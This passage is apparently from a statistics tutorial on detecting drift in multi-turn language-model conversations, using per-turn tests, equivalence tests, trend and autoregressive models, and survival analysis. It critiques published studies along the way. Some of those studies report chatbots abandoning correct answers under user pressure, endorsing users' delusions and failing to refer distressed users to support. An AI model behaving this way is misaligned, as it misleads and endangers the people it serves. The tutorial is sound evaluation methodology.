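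The assumption is only approximately right when turn 1 is the reference, because each turn's difference is symmetric by itself but the 19 differences are not symmetric together. If the violation rate is 5% throughout, a conversation with no violation at turn 1 and one violation later is common. Its mirror image, with violations at turn 1 and at all but one of the later turns, is very rare. The test should still work well with many conversations, because reversing the signs preserves the correlations between the turns' averages. With only about five violations at turn 1, it would be sensible to check the false positive rate by simulation.

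In the invented example, the largest-statistic test lowers the required z from 3.0 to about 2.9. The corrected p-value at turn 20 is about 0.09, compared with 0.14 under Bonferroni, so the test still does not detect the drift.

### Why gradual drift is easy to miss

The 19 tests don't take the order of the turns into account. If we shuffled turns 2 to 20, we would get the same p-values, although a steady rise in the violation rate is much better evidence of drift than the same rates in random order. Each test also leaves out the neighbouring turns, so violations at turns 17, 18 and 19 don't count as evidence when the analyst tests turn 20.

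Averaging several turns recovers much of this information. If the analyst had planned to compare the last four turns with the first four, the expected difference would be 8.0 points with a standard error of 1.8, which gives z = 4.3. A test of the slope on the same data would give a z of nearly 5.

Groppe and colleagues describe the cluster-based test, another way to use neighbouring turns. It adds up the statistics of consecutive turns that pass an uncorrected threshold, then compares the total with the largest cluster total from each round of sign flips. In the invented example, turns 14 to 20 would form one cluster if the results matched the true rates. A significant cluster is evidence of drift somewhere in the conversation, but does not show that any particular turn differs from turn 1.

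Testing separate turns works better when the analyst chooses a few in advance. With turns 5, 10 and 20, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0167, and the p-value of 0.007 at turn 20 is below it. Separate tests are also useful when the shape of the change is unknown, since a fitted straight line can average out a rise followed by a fall.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, models played students with ADHD in 28-message conversations. Four judges rated how strongly the symptoms came across after every four messages, which gave seven checkpoints. The researchers compared each of five kinds of reminder with the control arm at every checkpoint and applied a Bonferroni correction across all 35 tests.

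One group of models received the full persona description again after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. Its scores differed significantly from the control group's at checkpoints 3, 5 and 7, but not at 4 or 6. The effect of each reminder seems to have faded within a few messages. In the study's slope test, the reminders slowed the decline by 35%, but a single slope cannot show this alternating pattern.

Ten of the 35 tests could not have found an effect, because no reminder could affect the ratings before checkpoint 3. Leaving them out would have raised the significance threshold for each test from 0.0014 to 0.002. Comparisons at the first two checkpoints are still worth reporting to check that the groups started out alike, but they don't need to be in the same correction.

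### A noisy first turn

Every comparison in the invented example uses the same estimate of the violation rate at turn 1, which has a standard error of 2.2 points. If a batch has two violations at turn 1 instead of five by chance, all 19 differences increase by three points. Several significant turns in a row may therefore be partly due to an unusually low rate at turn 1 and should not count as independent confirmations.

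Groups can also differ at the start by chance. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, one group scored slightly lower than the control at the first checkpoint, before any reminder could have had an effect (p = 0.039 after correction, in an adjusted analysis). The researchers repeated their slope analysis after subtracting each conversation's first score, and the conclusions did not change.

Averaging the first few turns gives a steadier reference, but that average will include some drift if the change begins early. In the invented example, using turns 1 to 4 as the reference only raises z at turn 20 from 2.7 to 2.8, because most of the remaining noise comes from turn 20 itself.

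### The first significant turn is not the onset

Drift in the invented example begins at turn 2. If the observed rates matched the true rates, the first turn with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 would be turn 14 with 100 conversations and turn 7 with 400. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the first significant turn depends heavily on the number of conversations.

Rousselet measured this problem in simulated brain recordings where an effect began at 160 milliseconds. The typical estimate was 44 milliseconds late with the largest-statistic test and 22 milliseconds late with Benjamini–Hochberg, but 32% of the Benjamini–Hochberg estimates came before the true onset. Rousselet attributes these errors to the tests providing evidence only that an effect exists after a certain point, when an onset also requires that there was no effect before it. A method designed to detect change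 points had a smaller average error than any of the tests.

Choosing which turn to test after looking at the curve raises the false positive rate. An analyst who picks the most extreme turn and reports its uncorrected p-value has in effect run all 19 tests, so the rate is about 41% rather than 5%. Groppe and colleagues warn that tests chosen this way overstate significance by an unknown amount. An analyst who has already seen the curve can either correct for every turn that could have been chosen or test the chosen turn on new conversations.

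### Testing for stability

A non-significant result does not show that a model is stable. At turn 10 of the invented example, the true violation rate has almost doubled, from 5% to 9.5%, but the expected p-value is 0.14. Similarly, Harshavardhan found no significant change in confidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2, but with only 15 questions, the test would miss a true change as large as the one estimated for Gemini about 70% of the time.

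*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) compared answers given at the end of a conversation with answers to single questions. Hallucinations became significantly more common in only three of 13 models. *KnowMT-Bench* attributes the other results to the rarity of hallucinations rather than to stability. That explanation is reasonable, but data with so few hallucinations provide little evidence of a decline either.

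To support a claim of stability, an analyst can use an equivalence test. This requires choosing a margin in advance, the smallest change that would matter in practice. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests. One tests whether the change is above the lower limit of the margin, and the other tests whether it is below the upper limit. Both must be significant, so the reported p-value is the larger of the two. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin:

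estimate − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

estimate + 1.645 × standard error < +margin

In the invented example, the interval at turn 10 runs from −0.6 to 9.6. It includes zero and extends beyond the 5-point margin, so the result supports neither drift nor stability.

The choice of margin needs justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight models with similarly high "fidelity deviation". It used a margin of 5 percentage points because the gap between these models and the high-fidelity group was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also used a 5-point margin. One system was within 5 points of GPT-5.2 but only within 7 points of Claude Opus 4.6, so the article did not describe it as equivalent to Opus.

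A margin for drift should reflect the harm a change could cause. A 5-point rise in formatting errors may be tolerable, but the same rise in unsafe replies to people in crisis probably isn't.

Some studies instead calculate the smallest margin at which their data would pass an equivalence test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such margins but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence. If such margins counted as evidence, any study could claim stability by choosing a wide enough margin after seeing the results.

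Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If a model has a constant violation rate of 5% and the same within-conversation correlation of 0.3, then with 100 conversations the 90% interval for the change between two turns extends about 4.2 points on either side of the estimate. The model would pass a test with a 5-point margin only about 23% of the time, and raising this to 80% would take roughly 230 conversations.

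A claim that the model is stable at every turn requires all 19 comparisons to pass. The analyst does not need a Bonferroni correction, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim, but a stable model is even less likely to pass all 19 comparisons than to pass one. If only an increase in violations matters, the analyst can drop the lower limit, which raises the chance of passing a single comparison with 100 conversations from 23% to about 62%.

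## Fitting trends and time-series models

A trend model estimates a slope, the average change in a score or rate per turn. It uses the order of the turns, which per-turn tests ignore.

### One slope per conversation

The simplest method fits a straight line to each conversation and tests whether the average slope is zero. The slope of one conversation is

b = Σ (t − t̄) y_t / Σ (t − t̄)²

where y_t is the score at turn t and t̄ is the average turn number, 10.5 in the invented example. Late violations raise the slope and early ones lower it, and the turns at either end have the most influence. With 20 turns the denominator is 665, so a conversation whose only violation is at turn 20 has a slope of 9.5/665 = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points per turn.

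The analyst then has 100 slopes and can apply an ordinary t-test to them. In the invented example, their expected average is 0.5 points per turn with a standard error of 0.095, which gives z = 5.2, compared with 2.7 for the best per-turn test. A conversation's lasting tendency to score high or low largely cancels out of its slope, as it does in a comparison of two turns.

The z value of 5.2 assumes that every conversation has the same true slope. If the true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points per turn, z falls to 4.6. The earlier figure of nearly 5 lies in between because a constant correlation of 0.3 with a rising violation rate implies slopes with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points per turn.

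| Invented example, with different kinds of dependence | Standard error of the average slope | z |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences, same true slope | 0.095 points | 5.2 |
| Lasting differences, varying slopes | 0.108 points | 4.6 |
| Independent turns | 0.114 points | 4.4 |
| Carry-over only, r = 0.3 | 0.148 points | 3.4 |

Carry-over makes the slopes less precise because a short run of violations near one end of a conversation can look like a trend. The t-test accounts for this because its standard error is calculated from the spread of the 100 slopes. If the questions get harder, the analyst should subtract the control arm's scores before fitting the slopes.

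### Random intercepts and slopes

A mixed-effects model for drift adds an average slope, and a separate slope for each conversation, to the earlier random-effects model. For conversation c at turn t, it is

y_ct = β₀ + β₁(t − 1) + u_c + w_c(t − 1) + e_ct

Here β₀ is the average score at turn 1 and β₁ is the average slope. The terms u_c and e_ct have the same roles as before, but u_c is now called the random intercept. The random slope w_c is how much the conversation's slope differs from the average. When all conversations have the same length, the estimate of β₁ is the average of the slopes fitted separately to each conversation. When lengths differ, the mixed-effects model gives less weight to short conversations, whose slopes are less precise.

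A control arm adds two terms to the model, β₂A + β₃A(t − 1), where A is 1 for conversations with the full history and 0 for the control. The coefficient β₃ is the difference between the two arms' slopes, so it is the best measure of how fast drift grows.

Many analyses include a random intercept but no random slope, which assumes that every conversation changes at the same rate. If the rates differ, the standard error of β₁ is too small. In the invented example with varying slopes, it would be 0.095 instead of 0.108. If the same trend continued for 50 turns, the standard error would be about half as large as it should be, because extra turns make each slope estimate more precise but do not reduce the variation between slopes.

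The average slope does not give the share of conversations that drift. Suppose the average is 0.5 points per turn and the standard deviation across conversations is also 0.5. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, 84% of conversations are getting worse and 16% are improving. But the average and standard deviation would be the same if half the conversations drifted by 1 point per turn and the other half did not drift.

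Counting the positive slopes won't show which is true. In the invented example, the slope of a single conversation has a standard error of almost 1 point per turn, twice the average drift, and any conversation without violations has a fitted slope of exactly zero. Running each script 20 times would reduce the standard error of its average slope to about 0.2 points per turn, which is enough to identify scripts that cause fast drift.

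An average can also hide drift in a subgroup. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 18-turn conversations with seven models, which either played people with high, moderate or low ADHD symptoms or had no assigned persona. Three judges scored the symptoms on a 36-point scale at turns 6, 12 and 18. The mixed-effects model had one effect for each turn, shared by all personas. It explained 1.3% of the variance in the judges' scores, and *Stable Personas* cites this as confirmation of high stability over time.

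However, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also report that the high-symptom persona's score fell by 3.5 points and the moderate one's by 2.4, while the other two rose slightly. A shared turn effect averages these changes, so a separate slope for each persona would have been a better test. The 1.3% is small partly because the personas were designed to differ, so the choice of persona alone explained 80% of the variance. The judges also scored all the replies so far rather than just the latest ones, which probably makes the decline look smaller than it was.

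### Trends in yes-or-no scores

A straight line fitted to yes-or-no scores can predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. A logistic mixed-effects model avoids this by putting the line on the scale of the log-odds:

log(p_ct / (1 − p_ct)) = β₀ + β₁(t − 1) + u_c

where p_ct is the chance of a violation. In the invented example, the overall log-odds rise from −2.94 at turn 1 to −1.77 at turn 20, or by 0.062 per turn, so the odds of a violation grow by about 6% with each turn.

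The logistic slope β₁ describes change within a conversation with a given tendency to show the behaviour. This change is steeper than the change in the overall rate, which averages over conversations with very different tendencies. In the invented example, β₁ is roughly 0.10 if the tendencies are normally distributed and the within-conversation correlation is 0.3. An analyst who wants the rise in the overall rate should average the predicted rate over conversations at each turn instead of quoting β₁.

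A linear model is easier to interpret and often gives similar test results when rates stay well away from 0% and 100%. Mandujano Reyes recommends treating it as an approximation for yes-or-no scores and checking it against a logistic mixed model or a rank-based test.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, used logistic mixed models to study 16-turn conversations between chatbots and simulated users in growing distress. In one arm, the user also held a delusional belief. The outcome was whether each reply directed the user to professional or social support. The statistical model included the phase of distress, the arm, the interaction between them, and random intercepts for the persona and the conversation. The interaction, which corresponds to β₃, shows whether the gap between the arms widens as distress increases. Delusional framing made these referrals up to 4.5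 times less common.

This design controls well for changes in the user, because both arms follow the same distress schedule. But the model has no random slopes, and it estimates one interaction for all six chatbots. Without an added safety prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, while the other four did so in 41% to 61%. With chatbots this different, we can learn little about any one of them from an average.

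### Curved and levelling trends

Drift does not have to follow a straight line. A piecewise trend allows the slope to change at a turn k, known as the knot:

average score = β₀ + β₁ × min(t, k) + β₂ × max(0, t − k)

The slope is β₁ before the knot and β₂ after it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found that this form fitted the control conversations much better than a straight line, and better than a quadratic or logarithmic curve. The researchers fixed the knot in advance at the second checkpoint, just before reminders could first affect the ratings. This avoids searching for the position that gives the most impressive result.

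After the knot, the control group's symptom score fell by 2.39 points per checkpoint on a 54-point scale. Simple reminders and repeats of the full persona reduced this decline by 22% to 38%. Instructions that targeted the faded symptoms reduced it by 87%, to 0.32 points per checkpoint. Some of the mixed-effects models produced warnings that the data could not support all their random effects, but the slopes barely changed when the researchers refitted those models with other settings.

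Whether a trend levels off is a harder question. One way to describe levelling is

average score = L + (S − L) × r^(t − 1)

where S is the starting value, L is the level that the score approaches, and r is the share of the remaining gap left after each turn. The control group in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* started at 27.5 points and ended at 7.6, and the study reports that it was still declining at the end. However, a curve that levels off at 6 points, closing 35% of the gap at each checkpoint, has the same start, the same end and the same average slope after the knot. The study didn't include a curve of this kind in its comparison. Its scale also stops at zero, so the decline had to slow down eventually.

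It helps to measure L separately. Luz de Araujo and colleagues could do this because they also tested the same models without a persona. As the models lost their characters' traits, their personality scores moved towards those of the models without a persona. The scores could plausibly level off there, because a model that has lost its persona has no more of it to lose. The team reported bootstrap intervals and did not fit slopes, which suited their data because the quality of answers to general instructions in the task dialogues rose early and fell late, and a straight line could have missed both changes. However, each model had only 16 persona dialogues of each type, so a trend test should not treat the hundreds of test questions attached to them as independent.

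An apparent plateau can also result from conversations ending early. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user insists on a false belief for up to 25 turns, and a judge scores how firmly the model holds the correct position, from 4 down to 0. The conversation stops when the score reaches 0. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93 of 100 conversations had reached 0 by turn 10, so an average score at turn 11 would come from only the seven most resistant ones. That average could level off or even rise without the model becoming any firmer.

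Tang and colleagues keep collapsed conversations in the average by scoring them as zero after the collapse. On a scale where 1 means full strength at all 25 turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.13 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.44. This method is better than averaging only the conversations that have not collapsed, but it assumes that a collapsed model would never recover. They also found that falling scores did not reliably predict a later collapse.

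### Models in which each turn depends on the last

To include carry-over in a trend model, the analyst can let the errors depend on one another:

y_ct = β₀ + β₁(t − 1) + u_c + e_ct, with e_ct = φe_c,t−1 + ν_ct

The autoregressive coefficient φ is the share of one turn's deviation from the trend that remains at the next turn, and ν_ct is new random variation. With many conversations, the t-test on slopes makes the autoregressive term unnecessary. The term matters for a single very long conversation, such as the 1,242-turn coding session in *ContextEcho*, because there are no other conversations from which to estimate the standard error.

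Another version puts the previous score itself into the equation:

y_t = α + φy_t−1 + β(t − 1) + ν_t

In this version the long-run slope is β/(1 − φ), because each increase carries over to later turns. If φ is 0.3 and the score rises by 0.5 points per turn, β will be 0.35, and an analyst who reports β as the drift will understate it.

The value of φ also determines how an unusual turn affects later scores. If φ is 0, the next turn is unaffected. If φ is between 0 and 1, the deviation fades gradually, and if φ is 1, it never fades and the series is a random walk. A negative φ makes scores alternate above and below their usual level, and if φ is below −1, each swing is larger than the one before.

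### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

Dongre and colleagues used a model of this kind to argue that drift settles at a stable level. In their eight-turn rewriting task, the user's requests conflicted more and more with the original rules. The researchers regressed the change in each model's divergence from GPT-4.1, D, on its current level:

D_t+1 − D_t = a + bD_t + η_t

They interpreted a negative b as a restoring force, which pulls the divergence back down when it rises above its equilibrium. The equilibrium, −a/b, is the level at which the expected change is zero. All six estimates of b were negative.

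To see what b measures, suppose the divergence varies around a constant mean μ, with D_t+1 = μ + φ(D_t − μ) + ν. Subtracting D_t from both sides gives

D_t+1 − D_t = (1 − φ)μ + (φ − 1)D_t + ν

The fitted slope b is therefore φ − 1. If the values are independent noise around a constant mean, φ is 0 and b is −1. The covariance between the current level and the next change is then −σ², and the variance of the change is 2σ², so R² is 0.5.

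| Results of Dongre and colleagues | Slope b | Implied φ | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.04 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, with reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.049 | −0.05 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, with reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.432 | −0.43 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, with reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

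Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and two of these have an R² of 0.494, so they look just like independent noise. A stable level requires a slope b between −2 and 0, so a negative slope is not enough. The slope of −2.444 cannot describe an equilibrium, because it implies that a deviation of 10 would be followed by −14, then 21, then −30.

This is an example of regression to the mean. A very high measurement is usually high partly by chance. Chance is unlikely to raise the next measurement as much, so it tends to be lower. Measurement noise has this effect even if the underlying behaviour never returns to its earlier level. If noise accounts for half of the measurements' variance, it alone makes b about −0.5.

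The regression can be misleading, as in the invented example, where the violation rate rises at every turn and never levels off. If we pool the 100 conversations and regress each change on the current score, the expected slope is about −0.69, and −a/b gives an equilibrium of 10.2%. But the true rate passes 10.2% at turn 12 and reaches 14.5% by turn 20.

Short series make the problem worse, because estimates of φ from a few turns are too low on average. The bias is approximately −(1 + 3φ)/n for n pairs of successive turns. Dongre and colleagues seem to have had seven pairs per regression. Eight turns give seven changes, and all six of their rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven pairs and no ties. With seven pairs, a true φ of 0.5 would be estimated as about 0.14 on average, giving a slope of −0.86 instead of −0.5. Even a random walk, which has no equilibrium,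 would typically give a slope of roughly −0.6.

Economists use the Dickey–Fuller test for this situation. It uses the same regression but requires a more negative t statistic, below about −3.4 for seven pairs. If the regressions used seven pairs, the R² values imply that only LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders passes, at −3.6. The paper reports that bootstrap intervals for b stayed below zero in every case, but noise alone also gives a negative b.

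Their other arguments for an equilibrium are no stronger. They plot the average divergence over all turns so far and describe how it converges. Such an average always becomes smoother, because the eighth turn has a weight of only one-eighth, and if the divergence rose steadily the average would rise half as fast. They also derive a limit on the distance from equilibrium:

|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

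Here D* is the equilibrium, ε is the largest random disturbance and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The derivation assumes that λ is between 0 and 1, which means it assumes that deviations shrink, and that is the point at issue. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance.

A slope of −1 is not evidence of a restoring force. The regression gives this slope if a force removes every deviation within one turn, but also if the model's behaviour never moved and only the measurement varied.

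The more modest finding that divergence did not grow without limit over eight turns still holds. Divergence also stayed in a fairly narrow band when the same models played customers in a shop or airline simulation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests why its own scores kept falling while divergence here stayed bounded. In a task with a clear goal, the other party's requests may keep bringing the goal back into the conversation, whereas nothing in the paper's friendly chat about school restated the persona.

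### Disturbing the conversation on purpose

To show a restoring force, an analyst has to disturb the behaviour deliberately and measure whether it returns. For example, the analyst could choose a random half of the conversations, insert several replies that break the rule, and then continue all the conversations with the same user messages. If φ is 0.5, a 20-point gap between the two groups would shrink to 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. If there is no restoring force, the gap would remain. Random assignment removes the main source of regression to the mean, because the analyst no longer selects turns for being unusually high.

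*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used a design close to this one. A simulated user revealed increasingly personal matters up to turn 7, then returned to everyday facts for four turns. In the control arm, the user kept to everyday facts throughout. Judges scored four models on 26 behaviours, including whether the model accepted the user's view of the situation. Of the 104 combinations of model and behaviour, 38 differed between the arms at turn 7. Four turns later, 30 of these still differed, and the median gap was 58% of its original size.

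The researchers selected these 38 combinations because their gaps were large at turn 7, so we would expect regression to the mean to shrink them somewhat. To check this, they chose the combinations using half of the personas and measured the decline in the other half. Across 100 such estimates, the median decline was 0.0117 per turn, compared with 0.0102 in the main analysis, so selection does not explain the result.

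A more serious problem is that the user's latest message also differed between the arms at turn 7, when only one user revealed something painful. From turn 8 onwards, the messages were equally shallow. Part of the decline may be the end of the model's reaction to that one message, so turn 8 would be a better starting point for measuring the return.

Four turns are also too few to tell whether the gap would close completely. If it kept shrinking at a constant rate, Kwok and colleagues would have needed about 17 shallow turns to see 90% of it disappear. The answer may depend on the model, since the fitted share of the gap remaining after four turns ranged from 38% for Phi-4 to 78% for Qwen3-32B.

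Reminders are a disturbance in the opposite direction, and there is good evidence that they help. In the customer simulations, Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Compared with conversations without reminders, average divergence was 6% to 12% lower, and a judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile were 16% to 27% higher. These averages include the three turns before the first reminder, so the effect on later turns was probably larger. This comparison doesn't depend on the equilibrium theory. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated equilibrium for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

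In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the effect of reminders faded quickly. Groups with a fixed reminder schedule lost about 5 points between checkpoints when they received no reminder. When they received one, the average change was between a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 0.8. The fall may reflect a pull back towards the model's default behaviour, or it may have happened because the researchers removed each reminder from the context after a single reply. Another arm that kept the reminders in the context would show how much of the fall was due to their removal.

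## Modelling the time to the first failure

For some kinds of failure, the first occurrence matters more than the average rate. A reply that encourages a user's plan for suicide can do lasting harm even if every later reply is safe. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, can model how long a conversation continues before its first failure.

The event is the first reply that breaks the rule, and T is the turn at which it happens. The hazard at turn t is the chance of a first failure at that turn, given no failure before it:

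h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

A conversation is still free of failures after turn t only if it got through every turn up to t, so the survival curve is

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

Many conversations end before any failure, because the user leaves or the study stops at a fixed turn. These conversations are censored, meaning we know only that T is later than the last observed turn. Analysts will underestimate survival if they drop these conversations and overestimate it if they count them as permanent successes.

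### A survival curve by hand

The Kaplan–Meier method keeps each conversation in the calculation for as long as it lasted. In an invented example of ten conversations of at most eight turns, four have their first failure at turns 2, 4, 4 and 7, one user leaves after turn 5, and five conversations reach the end without a failure.

| Turn | Conversations at risk | First failures | Hazard | Survival curve |
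|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 2/9 | 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.70 × 5/6 = 0.58 |

The conversation whose user left is among those at risk at turn 4 but not at turn 7, when only six remain. Leaving it out altogether would give a final figure of 5/9, or 0.56, and counting it as a success would give 0.60.

Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the curve:

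S(t) × √Σ d/[n(n − d)]

where n is the number at risk and d the number of failures at each turn so far. At the end of this example it is 0.16, so the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 90%.

The median survival time is the first turn at which the curve reaches 50%. Here the curve stays above 50%, so the median is more than eight turns. The restricted mean survival time, which always exists, is the average number of turns up to the first failure, with each conversation counted only up to a chosen turn. In this example it is 6.5 turns out of eight.

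Analysts often use the log-rank test to compare two arms. At each turn, it calculates how many failures one arm would have if both arms had the same hazard, then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. It can miss a difference if one arm fails more often early and the other fails more often late.

### What the per-turn rates leave open

The violation rates in the main invented example do not determine its survival curve, which also depends on how violations cluster.

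| Invented example | Hazard at turn 1 | Hazard at turn 20 | Median time to first failure | No failure in 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, 5% at every turn, independent turns | 5% | 5% | 14 turns | 36% |
| Drift, independent turns | 5% | 14.5% | 10 turns | 13% |
| Drift, failures persist | 5% | 0.6% | Not reached | 85.5% |

The two rows with drift have the same violation rate at every turn. If turns are independent, the hazard equals the violation rate. If a model that has broken the rule keeps breaking it, new failures come only from the rise of half a percentage point per turn, so the hazard drops sharply after turn 1 even though violations become more common. The example has a within-conversation correlation of 0.3, so it falls between these two cases. In a beta-binomial model with the same average rate and correlation, about 56% of conversations have no violation.

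A survival curve falls even when there is no drift. With a constant hazard of 5% per turn, 64% of conversations would fail within 20 turns. Evidence of drift has to come from a hazard that rises compared with a control arm.

Survival analysis also uses no data from after the first failure. If turns were independent, it would use only about 1,050 of the 2,000 turns on average, and about 15 of the 100 conversations would still be at risk at turn 20, so it is a poor way to estimate the violation rate late in a conversation.

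### Three models of the hazard

The discrete-time logistic model is the most natural choice for turns. It is

log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α_t + βx

where α_t sets the baseline hazard at turn t and x is a feature such as the arm of the experiment. The analyst makes a table with a row for each turn up to the first failure or the end of observation, and fits an ordinary logistic regression. The ten conversations above would give 62 rows, four of them with a failure.

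Rows from the same conversation do not need a correction for dependence, because each row's hazard is conditional on no earlier failure. Conversations that share a user or a script still need one.

Cox's proportional hazards model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the features:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The analyst does not have to specify the shape of h₀(t). At each turn with a failure, the method compares the features of the conversation that failed with those of all the conversations still at risk. The model was designed for continuous time, in which no two failures coincide. Here many conversations fail at the same turn, so the software has to use an approximation.

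Cox's model assumes that the hazard ratio, exp(β), is the same at every turn, which is a poor fit for drift. At turn 1 neither arm has any history, so the ratio between the full-history arm and the control should be 1. If the history causes drift, the ratio then grows, reaching 2.9 at turn 20 in the invented example with independent turns. A single hazard ratio would average over this growth, which the study is meant to measure. Adding an interaction between arm and turn lets the effect of arm vary by turn in both the Cox and the logistic models.

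Accelerated failure time models describe the time to failure directly:

log T = μ + βx + σε

A feature stretches or shrinks the time to failure by the factor exp(β), so a factor of 0.5 means that conversations fail in half as many turns. The analyst must choose a distribution for ε. The hazard can rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant in a Weibull model, whereas it rises and then falls in a log-normal model. Both models assume that every conversation would fail eventually, which may be wrong for a language model that reliably follows a simple rule. A cure model allows for a share of conversations that never fail.

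These models also usually take one value of each feature per conversation. That value should be known when the conversation starts, because a feature measured over the whole conversation may depend on the conversation's length.

### Falling hazards

A hazard that falls from turn to turn can mean that conversations become safer, but it can also arise when each conversation's hazard is constant and some conversations are more likely to fail than others. Suppose half of the scripts have a constant hazard of 2% per turn and the other half have 20%. The overall hazard is 11% at turn 1. By turn 20, nearly all the high-hazard conversations have failed, and the hazard among the remaining conversations is 2.4%.

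Toby Ord first proposed that AI agents on long tasks have a constant hazard for each minute a person would need for the task. Later analyses found that a falling hazard fit better, and Ord changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that constant hazards which differ between tasks can produce many of the same curves as a falling hazard, so the curves alone cannot show whether the hazard within a task is constant or falling.

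Repeated runs can help. If every script has its own constant hazard h, the chance that two runs of a script both last t turns equals the chance that one run lasts 2t turns, because (1 − h)^t × (1 − h)^t = (1 − h)^(2t). In the example with two kinds of script, both chances are 34% for t = 10. If the hazard rises during a conversation, two runs are more likely to both last t turns than one run is to last 2t turns.

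Zhao applied a version of this test to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The results suggested a rising hazard for five frontier models in one data release, but the results from a later release depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Testing this is difficult partly because each task has only one length, so the test has to treat a long task as a short one that continues. Conversations are easier to study because the analyst sees every turn.

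*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, based on the marshmallow test of self-control in children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. The event is taking the small reward, and the study covers 84,540 runs with eight models.

On average across the experimental conditions, 17.6% of runs ended early, including 6.2% at the first step. The hazard therefore averaged only about 0.7% per step over the remaining 19 steps. We would expect this pattern from a mixture, and the models did differ greatly. Among the early endings that the researchers classified, 4,545 came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o-mini.

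Curves for separate models are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second peak in the hazard late in the run. If each run had a constant hazard, pooling the runs could only make the overall hazard fall, so the hazard must have changed during at least some runs. However, the agents could see the step number and may have reacted to it rather than to their history. A control arm could test this by starting new agents at step 15 without any history.

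Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a discrete-time logistic model with a separate baseline for each step. Telling the agent to play a child multiplied the odds of ending the run at a given step by 8.65, compared with playing an adult. Requiring the agent to question itself before each choice multiplied the odds by 1.10. In half of the conditions, agents saw what their peers had done, so their runs were not independent. This dependence could matter for the smaller effect but hardly for the larger one.

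The reported median of 17 steps is probably an average of the medians from separate experimental conditions, with completed runs counted as lasting to the end. It cannot be the median of the survival curve, which never falls below 82%. The paper describes it as the median among runs that ended early, but this does not fit the restricted mean of 16.47 steps. Runs that never ended early account for almost all of that mean, so the runs that did end early must have lasted fewer than five steps on average.

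### Does gradual change protect a conversation?

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival models to 36,951 turns from nine language models. Each conversation began with an exam-style question that the model answered correctly. The user then challenged the answer for up to eight rounds, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert who disagreed, and the first wrong answer counted as the failure event.

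The design has no arm in which the user repeats the question without pressure, so some failures may be ordinary variation. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 57% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in eight independent attempts.

Yubo Li and colleagues predicted failures from the distance between the embeddings of successive user messages, along with the topic, difficulty and model. They call this distance drift, though it measures changes in what the user writes rather than in the model's behaviour. A large jump from one message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o. But a high running total of these jumps was associated with survival 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that cumulative drift is "genuinely protective".

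The accelerated failure time models cannot support this conclusion, because they use summaries of the whole conversation. The running total never goes down, so longer conversations accumulate more. If every new message added 0.5, a conversation that failed at round 2 would have a total of 0.5 and one that reached round 8 would have 3.5. The model would associate high totals with long survival even if the content of the messages had no effect. Medical statisticians call this immortal time bias.

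Yubo Li and colleagues argue that the result is not an artefact because their Cox models agree with it. These models avoid the bias by using the total up to the current round and comparing conversations at the same round, but they are still open to a selection effect. If abrupt changes make failure more likely, as the study finds, the conversations that survive several of them will tend to be those that were less likely to fail anyway. A high total would then be associated with a low hazard even if it had no protective effect.

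The abstract for the study's ICLR 2026 presentation interprets the finding as adaptation in conversations that survive several shifts. The basic Cox model in *Time-To-Inconsistency* includes a term for unmeasured differences between conversations, but the one that estimates a separate effect of drift for each language model does not.

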